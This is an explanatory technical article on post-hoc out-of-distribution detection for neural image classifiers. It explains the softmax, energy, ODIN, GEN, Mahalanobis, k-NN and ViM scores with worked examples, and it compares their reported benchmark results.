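# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection for neural classifiers

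## What a post-hoc detector does and what it reads

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A neural network trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and explains that the network learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane shares some of the features that mark a cat, the output will be "cat", although the two look nothing alike. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an early measurement of the effect, in which a classifier of handwritten digits,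 given random noise, predicted digits with an average confidence of 91%.

A post-hoc detector is a small piece of code added to a trained classifier. For each input, it takes numbers that the network already produces, or that need only a little extra computation, reduces them to a single score, and flags the input if the score is low. What happens next depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling in a human, steering towards a safe state, or giving no prediction. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the example of a food-sorting plant, where the unfamiliar input might be foreign material that could set off an allergy.

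### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, defines this more precisely, calling one distribution OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the other has almost none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals, because a car labelled "car" has no chance of appearing there.

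Taken literally, "another source" would also cover a new camera or a foggy morning, so researchers distinguish two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, a familiar class looks different, as in a blurred photo or a cartoon of a dog. Under semantic shift, a new class appears. Detectors usually target only semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, explains that a classifier should handle a dog in bad light, so that image counts as ID. Unless a paper states otherwise, OOD therefore means an input from a class that is missing from the training labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues add the condition that no object from a training class may be visible in an OOD test image, even in the background. A photograph labelled "sky" fails this condition if it shows a plane and the classifier has a class for planes.

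An unusual input is not necessarily OOD. A hairless cat, for example, is rare but still a cat. Li and colleagues distinguish detecting such outliers within the training distribution from detecting inputs that come from outside it.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training classes. For the cat and dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and an aeroplane far-OOD. There is no fixed boundary between the two. *COOkeD* uses near-OOD for test sets that show only a semantic shift, and far-OOD for those that also differ markedly in general appearance, which makes them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues sort test sets by content when the training set has few classes. They found this ambiguous for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, because it has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.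 Near-OOD on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for existing detectors", and detectors can be expected to do worse there.

### From an image to a label

Most detectors work from the last few steps of the classifier's computation. They are usually tested on ResNet-50, a convolutional network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. The final block outputs 2,048 feature maps, each 7 by 7.

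The network then replaces each map with its mean, a step called global average pooling that comes from *Network In Network* (2013). This reduces about 100,000 numbers to 2,048. Averaging loses where in the picture a pattern occurred but keeps how strongly it occurred overall. The resulting vector, h, holds the penultimate features, so called because only one layer of weights is left.

That last layer has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k. It computes one raw output per class, the logit:

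zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs is given an image of an aeroplane and produces a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, so none is left for "neither". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the large number of confident errors to this effect.

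A detector can use information from several points in this chain. Krumpl and colleagues sorted the 21 detectors in their 2026 comparison by the information each one uses. Seven work mainly from logits or probabilities, four from penultimate features, and seven from a combination of the two. Two use earlier layers, and one uses gradients, which measure how a loss would respond to small changes in the network. Eighteen of the 21 therefore depend on the end of the computation. The logits are a function of the features, so they add no new information about the image. Li and colleagues point out that if an aeroplane and a cat had identical feature vectors, no score based on features or logits could separate them.

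Vision transformers reach the penultimate vector by another route. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224-pixel square, and map each patch to a vector called a token. Every token also receives a learned code for its position. In front of the patches they place one extra token, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and serves to collect information from the rest. The tokens exchange information through attention, which *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics, describes as a weighted average. For token i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every token j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It compares the query with each key and puts the results through a softmax:

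αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one over j, and the output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. The Base model does this in twelve layers, each with twelve sets of weights in parallel. At the end, the network drops the patch tokens and keeps the class token, a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the input to the last layer, as the pooled features are in ResNet.

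Of the two kinds of penultimate vector, only the vision transformer's can contain negative entries. ResNet ends each block with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, x) and so replaces negative numbers with zero. Every entry in the final feature maps is therefore zero or more, and so is every average of them. The vision transformer ends with layer normalisation (LayerNorm). As defined in *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016), it subtracts the mean from one input's activations at one layer, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Activations of 1, 2 and 6, for example, have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, and become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 before gain and bias. Subtracting the mean makes some values negative unless all of them were equal, and the learned gain and bias do not generally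 undo that.

Whether penultimate activations can be negative matters for detectors that clip, prune or rescale them, because some of these detectors divide one sum of activations by another and rely on both sums being positive. Most strong networks do produce negative activations. Of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models listed in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have penultimate activations that are never negative.

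### The decision rule, and why people add it afterwards

Whatever it uses, a detector ends in the same comparison. With S(x) for the score of input x and λ for a threshold, the rule is:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag it as OOD

A higher score means a more familiar input. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, score "OOD-ness" instead, and changing the sign converts one into the other. If the detector accepts the input, the system keeps the classifier's label.

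The alternative to a post-hoc detector is to train the classifier differently from the start, with a modified loss, a modified architecture or a supply of outlier images. Krumpl and colleagues argue against this on practical grounds. Retraining takes a lot of compute, while a post-hoc detector runs on an existing network and doesn't change its accuracy on familiar inputs. A post-hoc detector also needs no prior exposure to OOD data, which helps because nobody knows before deployment what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

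In the ImageNet results of Zhang and colleagues, every post-hoc method has the same classification accuracy, 76.18%, because they all use the same network. Of the six retrained networks with a reported accuracy, four scored lower, the lowest at 72.81%, and two scored slightly higher. A post-hoc detector can still wrongly flag a familiar input, and the user may then get no label even if the classifier's label would have been correct.

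A detector described as needing "no OOD data" can run without OOD examples, but its published performance may depend partly on them. Many detectors have a setting to choose, such as the percentage of activations to prune. Guglielmo and Masana note that people typically tune the activation-editing methods on a set of outliers, and Krumpl and colleagues tuned such settings on held-out data that included OOD images.

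Detectors also differ in what they need from the training set. Some need only the network and the input. One is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Others also need statistics collected beforehand by running ID images through the network. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the centre of the nearest class, needs labelled images to compute a mean vector for every class and a covariance matrix. For ResNet-50, the means contain about two million numbers and the matrix about four million. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, needs only one number, the cap, which can be set using unlabelled images. Someone who downloads a trained network without its training data can therefore use the energy score immediately, but must find a labelled sample from the same source before using Mahalanobis distance.

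### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers compute scores for a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and measure how well the scores separate the two. The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

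If two ID images have scores 3 and 1, and two OOD images have scores 2 and 0, there are four pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image has the higher score in three of them (3 vs. 2, 3 vs. 0 and 1 vs. 0) and the lower score in the fourth (1 vs. 2), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

The ROC curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold is lowered. At a threshold of 3, the detector accepts half the ID images and no OOD images. At 2 it accepts half of each, at 1 all the ID images and half the OOD images, and at 0 everything. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, which is again 0.75.

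Only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier can be highly confident about random noise and still be useful as a detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, a classifier was 91% confident about noise, but its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, with ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as ID.

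Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95s. Suppose both are tested on four ID and four OOD images. Accepting at least 95% of the ID images then means accepting all four.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 8, 7, 6, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Detector B | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 8, 3, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 25% |

Both detectors rank 12 of the 16 pairs correctly. Detector A gives one familiar image such a low score that any threshold low enough to accept it also accepts every OOD image. Detector B gives one OOD image a very high score, but a threshold that accepts every familiar image can still reject all the other OOD images.

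Published FPR95 figures need care because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use, and some papers that do not specify either. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their threshold must catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 is not. With OOD as positive, Detector A would score 25% and Detector B 100%.

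## Scoring the classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the logits or the softmax probabilities computed from them. Common scores of this kind are maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, ODIN and generalized entropy. Each reduces the values for all classes to a single number, but they discard different information.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the probability of the predicted class as a score:

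S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Using the classifier's highest class probability as a score needs no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. This probability often overstates how likely the prediction is to be correct, but it can still rank inputs well. In one paper, the score separated images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. On a harder task in the same paper, a text classifier was trained on 15 newsgroup topics, and the score separated them from five left-out topics with an AUROC of only 0.75.

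Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the maximum softmax probability to find wrong answers on familiar inputs. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, even though the wrong answers had an average probability of 80%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores were still the best at catching misclassifications, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. A low maximum probability often means that two known classes received similar probabilities, which doesn't make the input novel.

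### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and their sum by the same factor, so the probabilities stay as they were. The overall level of the logits is lost. Two scores keep it. The first is the maximum logit, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed as a new baseline:

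S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

The second is the energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The name "energy" comes from physics, where likely states have low energy. Liu and colleagues therefore define energy with a minus sign, then remove the sign for detection so that a higher score means a more familiar input. Both scores need only the logits and take negligible time to compute.

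Here are the three scores for three inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Input | Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 6 | 6.01 |
| B | 2, −3, −4 | 0.991 | 2 | 2.01 |
| C | 9, 8.5, 1 | 0.62 | 9 | 9.47 |

B's logits are A's with 4 subtracted from each, so softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, but B's energy score is 4 lower. Input C has the lowest maximum probability of the three because two classes are almost tied, but it has the highest energy score because the logits for both of these known classes are large. A detector based on maximum probability would flag C first, while one based on energy would flag B first.

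The three scores are closely related. Write m for the largest logit and r for log Σₖ exp(zₖ − m), which measures how strongly the other classes compete with the top one. Then:

- maximum logit = m
- energy score = m + r
- log of the maximum probability = −r

For input C, m is 9 and r is 0.47, which gives an energy score of 9.47 and a softmax probability of exp(−0.47), or 0.62. The value of r ranges from near zero, when one class dominates, to log K, when all K classes tie. Log K is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Maximum logit and energy therefore usually rank inputs similarly, while softmax probability can rank them quite differently.

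Competition between classes raises the energy score and lowers the softmax probability, and it isn't obvious which effect is better for detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) makes a similar decomposition and compares energy, softmax probability and the top logit on three networks. On MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, energy had the lowest FPR95 and softmax probability had a much higher one. On a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows, the top logit alone worked best.

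The energy score can also fail to reflect ambiguity. An input with one logit of 9.47 and negligible others would get the same score as C, although only C is ambiguous. The maximum logit score doesn't use the values of the other logits at all.

### When energy should beat softmax probability

Energy works better than softmax when an unfamiliar input produces weak logits but one class still leads clearly, as with input B. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Softmax hardly distinguished a familiar image from a photograph of a house number, giving them probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but the images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

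The other favourable case is a familiar input that resembles several known classes, like input C. This should happen more often as the number of classes grows. ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a network can give an ordinary image a low probability because its exact class is hard to determine. Softmax probability then flags the image as unfamiliar. The largest logit, however, does not shrink merely because a similar class also has a large logit.

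Their experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, with ten fairly distinct classes, maximum logit and maximum probability had almost the same average AUROC, 0.902 and 0.901. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories, maximum logit raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 against computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 against real photographs of 69 other kinds of scene.

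Maximum logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. Their probabilities don't have to add up to one, so they don't use a softmax. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax anyway to such a classifier for the COCO dataset, the AUROC was 19.6 percentage points lower than with the maximum logit.

Liu and colleagues use the training loss to explain why familiar inputs should have higher logits. For a correct class y, the loss is −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. They argue that the net effect raises the energy score of training images, and they describe energy as aligned with the density of the training data, meaning how common inputs of that kind are.

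The training loss gives only weak support to the claim that the energy score tracks input density. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine their overall level. Training also includes no OOD images, so the loss does not require their logits to be low. They are often lower anyway, but this is an observation about particular networks. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) point out in *TriScore*, a paper on combining detectors, that some classes get systematically larger logits than others even on in-distribution images, so a high energy score may partly reflect which class the network chose. In their ImageNet results, energy detected OOD images better than softmax probability for two convolutional networks and worse for two transformers.

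Liu and colleagues' original experiments used a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, and six OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers. Energy was therefore much better at the threshold FPR95 uses, but only slightly better at ranking inputs overall. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%.

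### ODIN

ODIN is older than maximum logit and energy and keeps the softmax, but changes what goes into it. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It has two parts. The first divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The second changes the image slightly. ODIN computes the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

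x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The score is S(x̃; T), the top probability for the altered image.

A high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but small differences are enough because a detector uses only the order of the scores. At T = 1000, inputs A and B both have a top probability of 0.33456 and C has 0.33428. At high temperatures, the order depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5.5 for A and B and 4.25 for C. The score therefore reflects all the logits instead of mainly the gap between the top two, though it is still the same for A and B.

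Liang and colleagues explain why a high temperature helps. A photograph of a dog produces a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and low ones for "car" and "truck". At T = 1, the similarity to a cat lowers the top probability, even though a real dog would be expected to show that similarity. An unfamiliar image more often produces one large logit and a group of similar small ones. A high temperature reduces how much a single close second logit lowers the score.

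The image change helps detection because it usually raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. For a small ε, it raises the log of the top probability by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum was usually larger for familiar images, even when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same initial score. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

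ODIN takes more compute than the other output scores because it needs a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second forward pass on the altered image. It also needs access to the weights.

In the best-known result, the classifier was a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones) trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. Someone deploying a detector would not normally have such images, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

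High temperatures do not help the energy score in the same way. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1000 and found that larger values made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, so they recommend T = 1, which leaves nothing to tune. Separation gets worse because the energy score with temperature, T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), is approximately the average logit plus a constant when T is large. The average reflects little of the evidence for any one class. In the multi-label experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, the average logit had an AUROC of 0.48 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other, close to chance, while the maximum logit had about 0.90 on both.

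### Generalized entropy

Some classifiers are available only as a service that returns probabilities. The level of the logits is then gone for good, and neither energy nor maximum logit is possible. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed a score for this situation. It sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, keeps the top M, and computes

S(x) = −Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ

where m runs from 1 to M. They recommend γ = 0.1 and, for the thousand classes of ImageNet, M = 100. The sum is a generalized entropy, a measure of how far the prediction is from putting all its probability on one class. The minus sign makes a more decided prediction score higher.

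The maximum probability does not reflect how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose the classifier gives the top class a probability of 0.9 for each of two inputs. If a single other class has the remaining 0.1 for the first input, its GEN score is −1.57. If ten classes share the 0.1 equally for the second, its score is −7.09, so it looks much less familiar.

The small exponent makes the score very sensitive to small probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.50 to the sum, more than half of the 0.87 that a class with a probability of 0.5 adds. In Shannon entropy, which sums −p log p, the smaller probability would contribute only 2% as much as the larger one. This sensitivity is useful among the leading classes but harmful among the least likely ones. Nine hundred classes with a probability of one in a hundred million each would together add 143 to the sum, more than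 the top hundred classes could add. Small random changes among these classes would outweigh everything else in the score, so GEN leaves them out.

In the three-class example, GEN gives A and B the same score, −1.78, and gives C a lower one, −2.16. Like maximum probability, it therefore doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, and it rates an input as less familiar when the probability is split between known classes. Computing GEN requires only a sort and a short sum.

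Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD datasets. On average, AUROC was 0.857 for GEN, 0.820 for ODIN, 0.819 for maximum logit, 0.816 for maximum probability and 0.801 for energy. They examined different values of γ and M on the same OOD datasets, which may have slightly inflated GEN's scores, but they report that GEN also outperformed the comparable methods on two datasets they had not used before.

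Results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the level of the logits was informative, and energy was the best of the five scores at 0.949, compared with 0.893 for maximum probability. The level was misleading on DeiT-B/16, a transformer of nearly the same size trained with a different recipe. Energy fell to 0.728 on that network, below maximum probability at 0.794 and GEN at 0.846.

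### What harder tests did to the gains

The ODIN paper reported a much smaller improvement on OOD images that were similar to the training data. Liang and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as OOD, so the OOD images looked much like the training images. With a DenseNet trained on the 80 classes, ODIN cut FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7% on TinyImageNet crops, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the 20 held-out classes.

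Zhang and colleagues later included near-OOD tests in their benchmark. They dropped the resized versions of two datasets used in the ODIN experiments, because resizing had left visible artifacts that made detection trivial, and they tuned detectors on OOD images whose classes did not appear in the test. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ODIN had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.829, lower than the 0.880 for maximum probability, the method it was meant to improve. The network had also changed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the new test alone.

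Their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 show where some of the gains survived:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |

On far-OOD images, all three newer scores beat maximum probability by about four percentage points. On near-OOD images, the best of them beats it by half a point, and the other two score slightly below it. Difficulty also varies among near-OOD datasets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that energy has an AUROC of 0.797 on NINCO, a set of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand, and 0.721 on SSB-hard, which draws its unfamiliar classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

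GEN was introduced too late to be included in that comparison. Gursoy and Mansard tested it on a ResNet-50 with the same datasets and averaged the near-OOD and far-OOD results. GEN scored 0.833, compared with 0.830 for maximum logit and 0.806 for maximum probability.

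## Scoring the position of an input's features

Every score in the previous section depends on the logits, and each logit measures the penultimate features h only along one class's weight vector. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 weight vectors. Therefore h can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, so an unfamiliar image can produce ordinary logits from features unlike those of any training image.

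Feature-based detectors record where the training images lie in feature space and score a new image by its position relative to them. They differ mainly in how they represent the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two extremes: Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each class as an ellipsoid around a mean, and nearest-neighbour distance, which keeps the training features and assumes very little about their shape.

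### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the version now in use, which needs only the penultimate features. The first step is to average the training features of each class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σᵢ hᵢ, summed over the N_c training images of class c

The next step measures how images spread around the mean of their own class, pooled over all N training images. This gives one covariance matrix V:

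V = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_c(i))(hᵢ − μ_c(i))ᵀ, where c(i) is the class of image i

For a new image, the detector computes a squared distance to every class mean, keeps the smallest and changes its sign:

d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

The inverse of V rescales each direction by how much familiar images vary along it. Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is then a²/4 + b²/0.25. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and has a squared distance of 1. The point (0, 1) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is two standard deviations away and has a squared distance of 4.

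The covariance matrix V also accounts for features that rise and fall together. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of about 1.05 from the mean, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20, because features this strongly correlated rarely take opposite values, even though 1 and −1 are each common on their own.

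The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the covariance matrix V. The log density of class c at h is then −d_c/2 plus a constant shared by all classes, so the class with the smallest distance makes the features most probable. Sharing V is partly a necessity, because a separate 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix estimated for each ImageNet class would have no inverse. Each class has about 1,300 training images, and the deviations of 1,300 vectors from their mean span at most 1,299 directions.

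### Subtracting a class-blind distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version in 2021, aimed at near-OOD inputs. It subtracts d₀, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training features, computed with a covariance matrix that ignores the labels:

S(x) = −min_c [d_c(x) − d₀(x)]

Suppose the example has three equally common classes, with means at −4.9, 0 and 4.9 on the first axis and at 0 on the second. The class-blind variance is about 20 along the first axis, because it includes the gaps between classes, and still 0.25 along the second. For the point (0, 1), both distances are 4, so their difference is 0. For (2, 0), the class distance is 1 and the class-blind distance is 0.2, so the difference is 0.8. The relative score therefore rates (2, 0) as less familiar, reversing the plain score's order. It discounts deviations along directions that do not separate the classes.

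The relative version should help most when a novel image shares the general appearance of the training data. Müller and Hein's results for 44 ImageNet classifiers fit that expectation. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the relative version's average FPR95 was about 4.6 percentage points lower than the plain version's. Across five OOD datasets, the difference was only 0.7 points.

### Normalising the length first

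Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein tested it on two ImageNet classifiers. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2% with a SwinV2 transformer that had 87.1% accuracy, and 31.3% with a vision transformer that had 84.5%.

Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a space with a thousand dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian should all have nearly the same length, but in the SwinV2 network lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not, and many OOD images had short vectors. Artificially lengthening the OOD features improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. The same problem explains why the detector accepts some synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour pictures,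 which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The method then computes the class means and covariance matrix from the normalised training features and is otherwise unchanged. Only the direction of the features now affects the score. On the SwinV2 network, normalisation reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over the 44 networks and five OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Without normalisation, the detector failed between 5 and 14 of 17 synthetic noise tests, depending on which of three networks it used, but it failed none with normalisation.

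Normalisation made detection worse on three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers trained with a recipe that already gives feature vectors of consistent length, so there was little to correct. The third was a ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier confirm that Mahalanobis++ improves on the plain version but find that the improvement matters less on small datasets. On those datasets, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% on vision transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet, it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons.

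### Distance to the k-th nearest training image

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the Gaussian assumption. It stores the normalised features of the training images, measures the distance from the new image to each of them, and takes the k-th smallest:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

Here ĥ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single stray or mislabelled training image. Since all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between any two is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle.

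Nearest-neighbour distance has an advantage over Mahalanobis distance when a class forms more than one cluster. Ignoring normalisation, suppose a class has six training images at −3.1, −3, −2.9, 2.9, 3 and 3.1 on one axis. Their mean is 0, so a new image at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although the nearest training image is 2.9 away. A new image at 3.05, in the middle of a cluster, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1. With k = 3, the neighbour distances are 3 for the image at 0 and 0.15 for the image at 3.05, which correctly ranks the image at 0 as more unusual.

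Despite this flexibility, k-NN did worse than Mahalanobis++ in Müller and Hein's tests. Its average FPR95 over the 44 ImageNet networks was 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, k-NN did slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance, at 50.9% against 52.5%, but Mahalanobis++ again did better, at 44.1%.

Hubness is one suspected cause of k-NN's failures. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. If some training images are hubs, an unfamiliar image may appear close to the training data just because it is close to a hub. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) attributes a failure on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to hubness. There, k-NN with 1% of the ImageNet training images had an AUROC of 0.448, which is worse than chance. The paper does not report how often each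 stored image appears as a neighbour, which would test the explanation directly. The AUROC also varied with the amount of stored data, falling to 0.370 with 10% of the images and rising to 0.778 with all of them.

### ViM and the residual

Other detectors focus on the part of the features that has little influence on the class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM; Wang et al., 2022) finds the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features, then splits a new feature vector into a part inside that subspace and a residual outside it. Images like the training data have small residuals almost by definition, so a large residual suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

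ViM turns the length of the residual, ‖r‖, into an extra logit for an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. A constant α brings it to the same scale as the real logits. A softmax over all the logits then gives the imaginary class a probability, and the detector flags the image if that probability is high. This ranks images in the same order as

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − α‖r‖

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. If two images both have an energy score of 10, and α‖r‖ is 1 for the first and 6 for the second, their ViM scores are 9 and 4.

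Published descriptions differ on which subspace ViM uses. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it as the main subspace of the training features, as does *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). Yang, Kim and Bahk describe the residual as lying in the classifier's null space, the set of directions that change no logit. The distinction matters on ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes. With more weight vectors than dimensions, generally no direction is orthogonal to all of them, so a null-space residual would be zero for every image. The training features can still vary much less along some directions than others.

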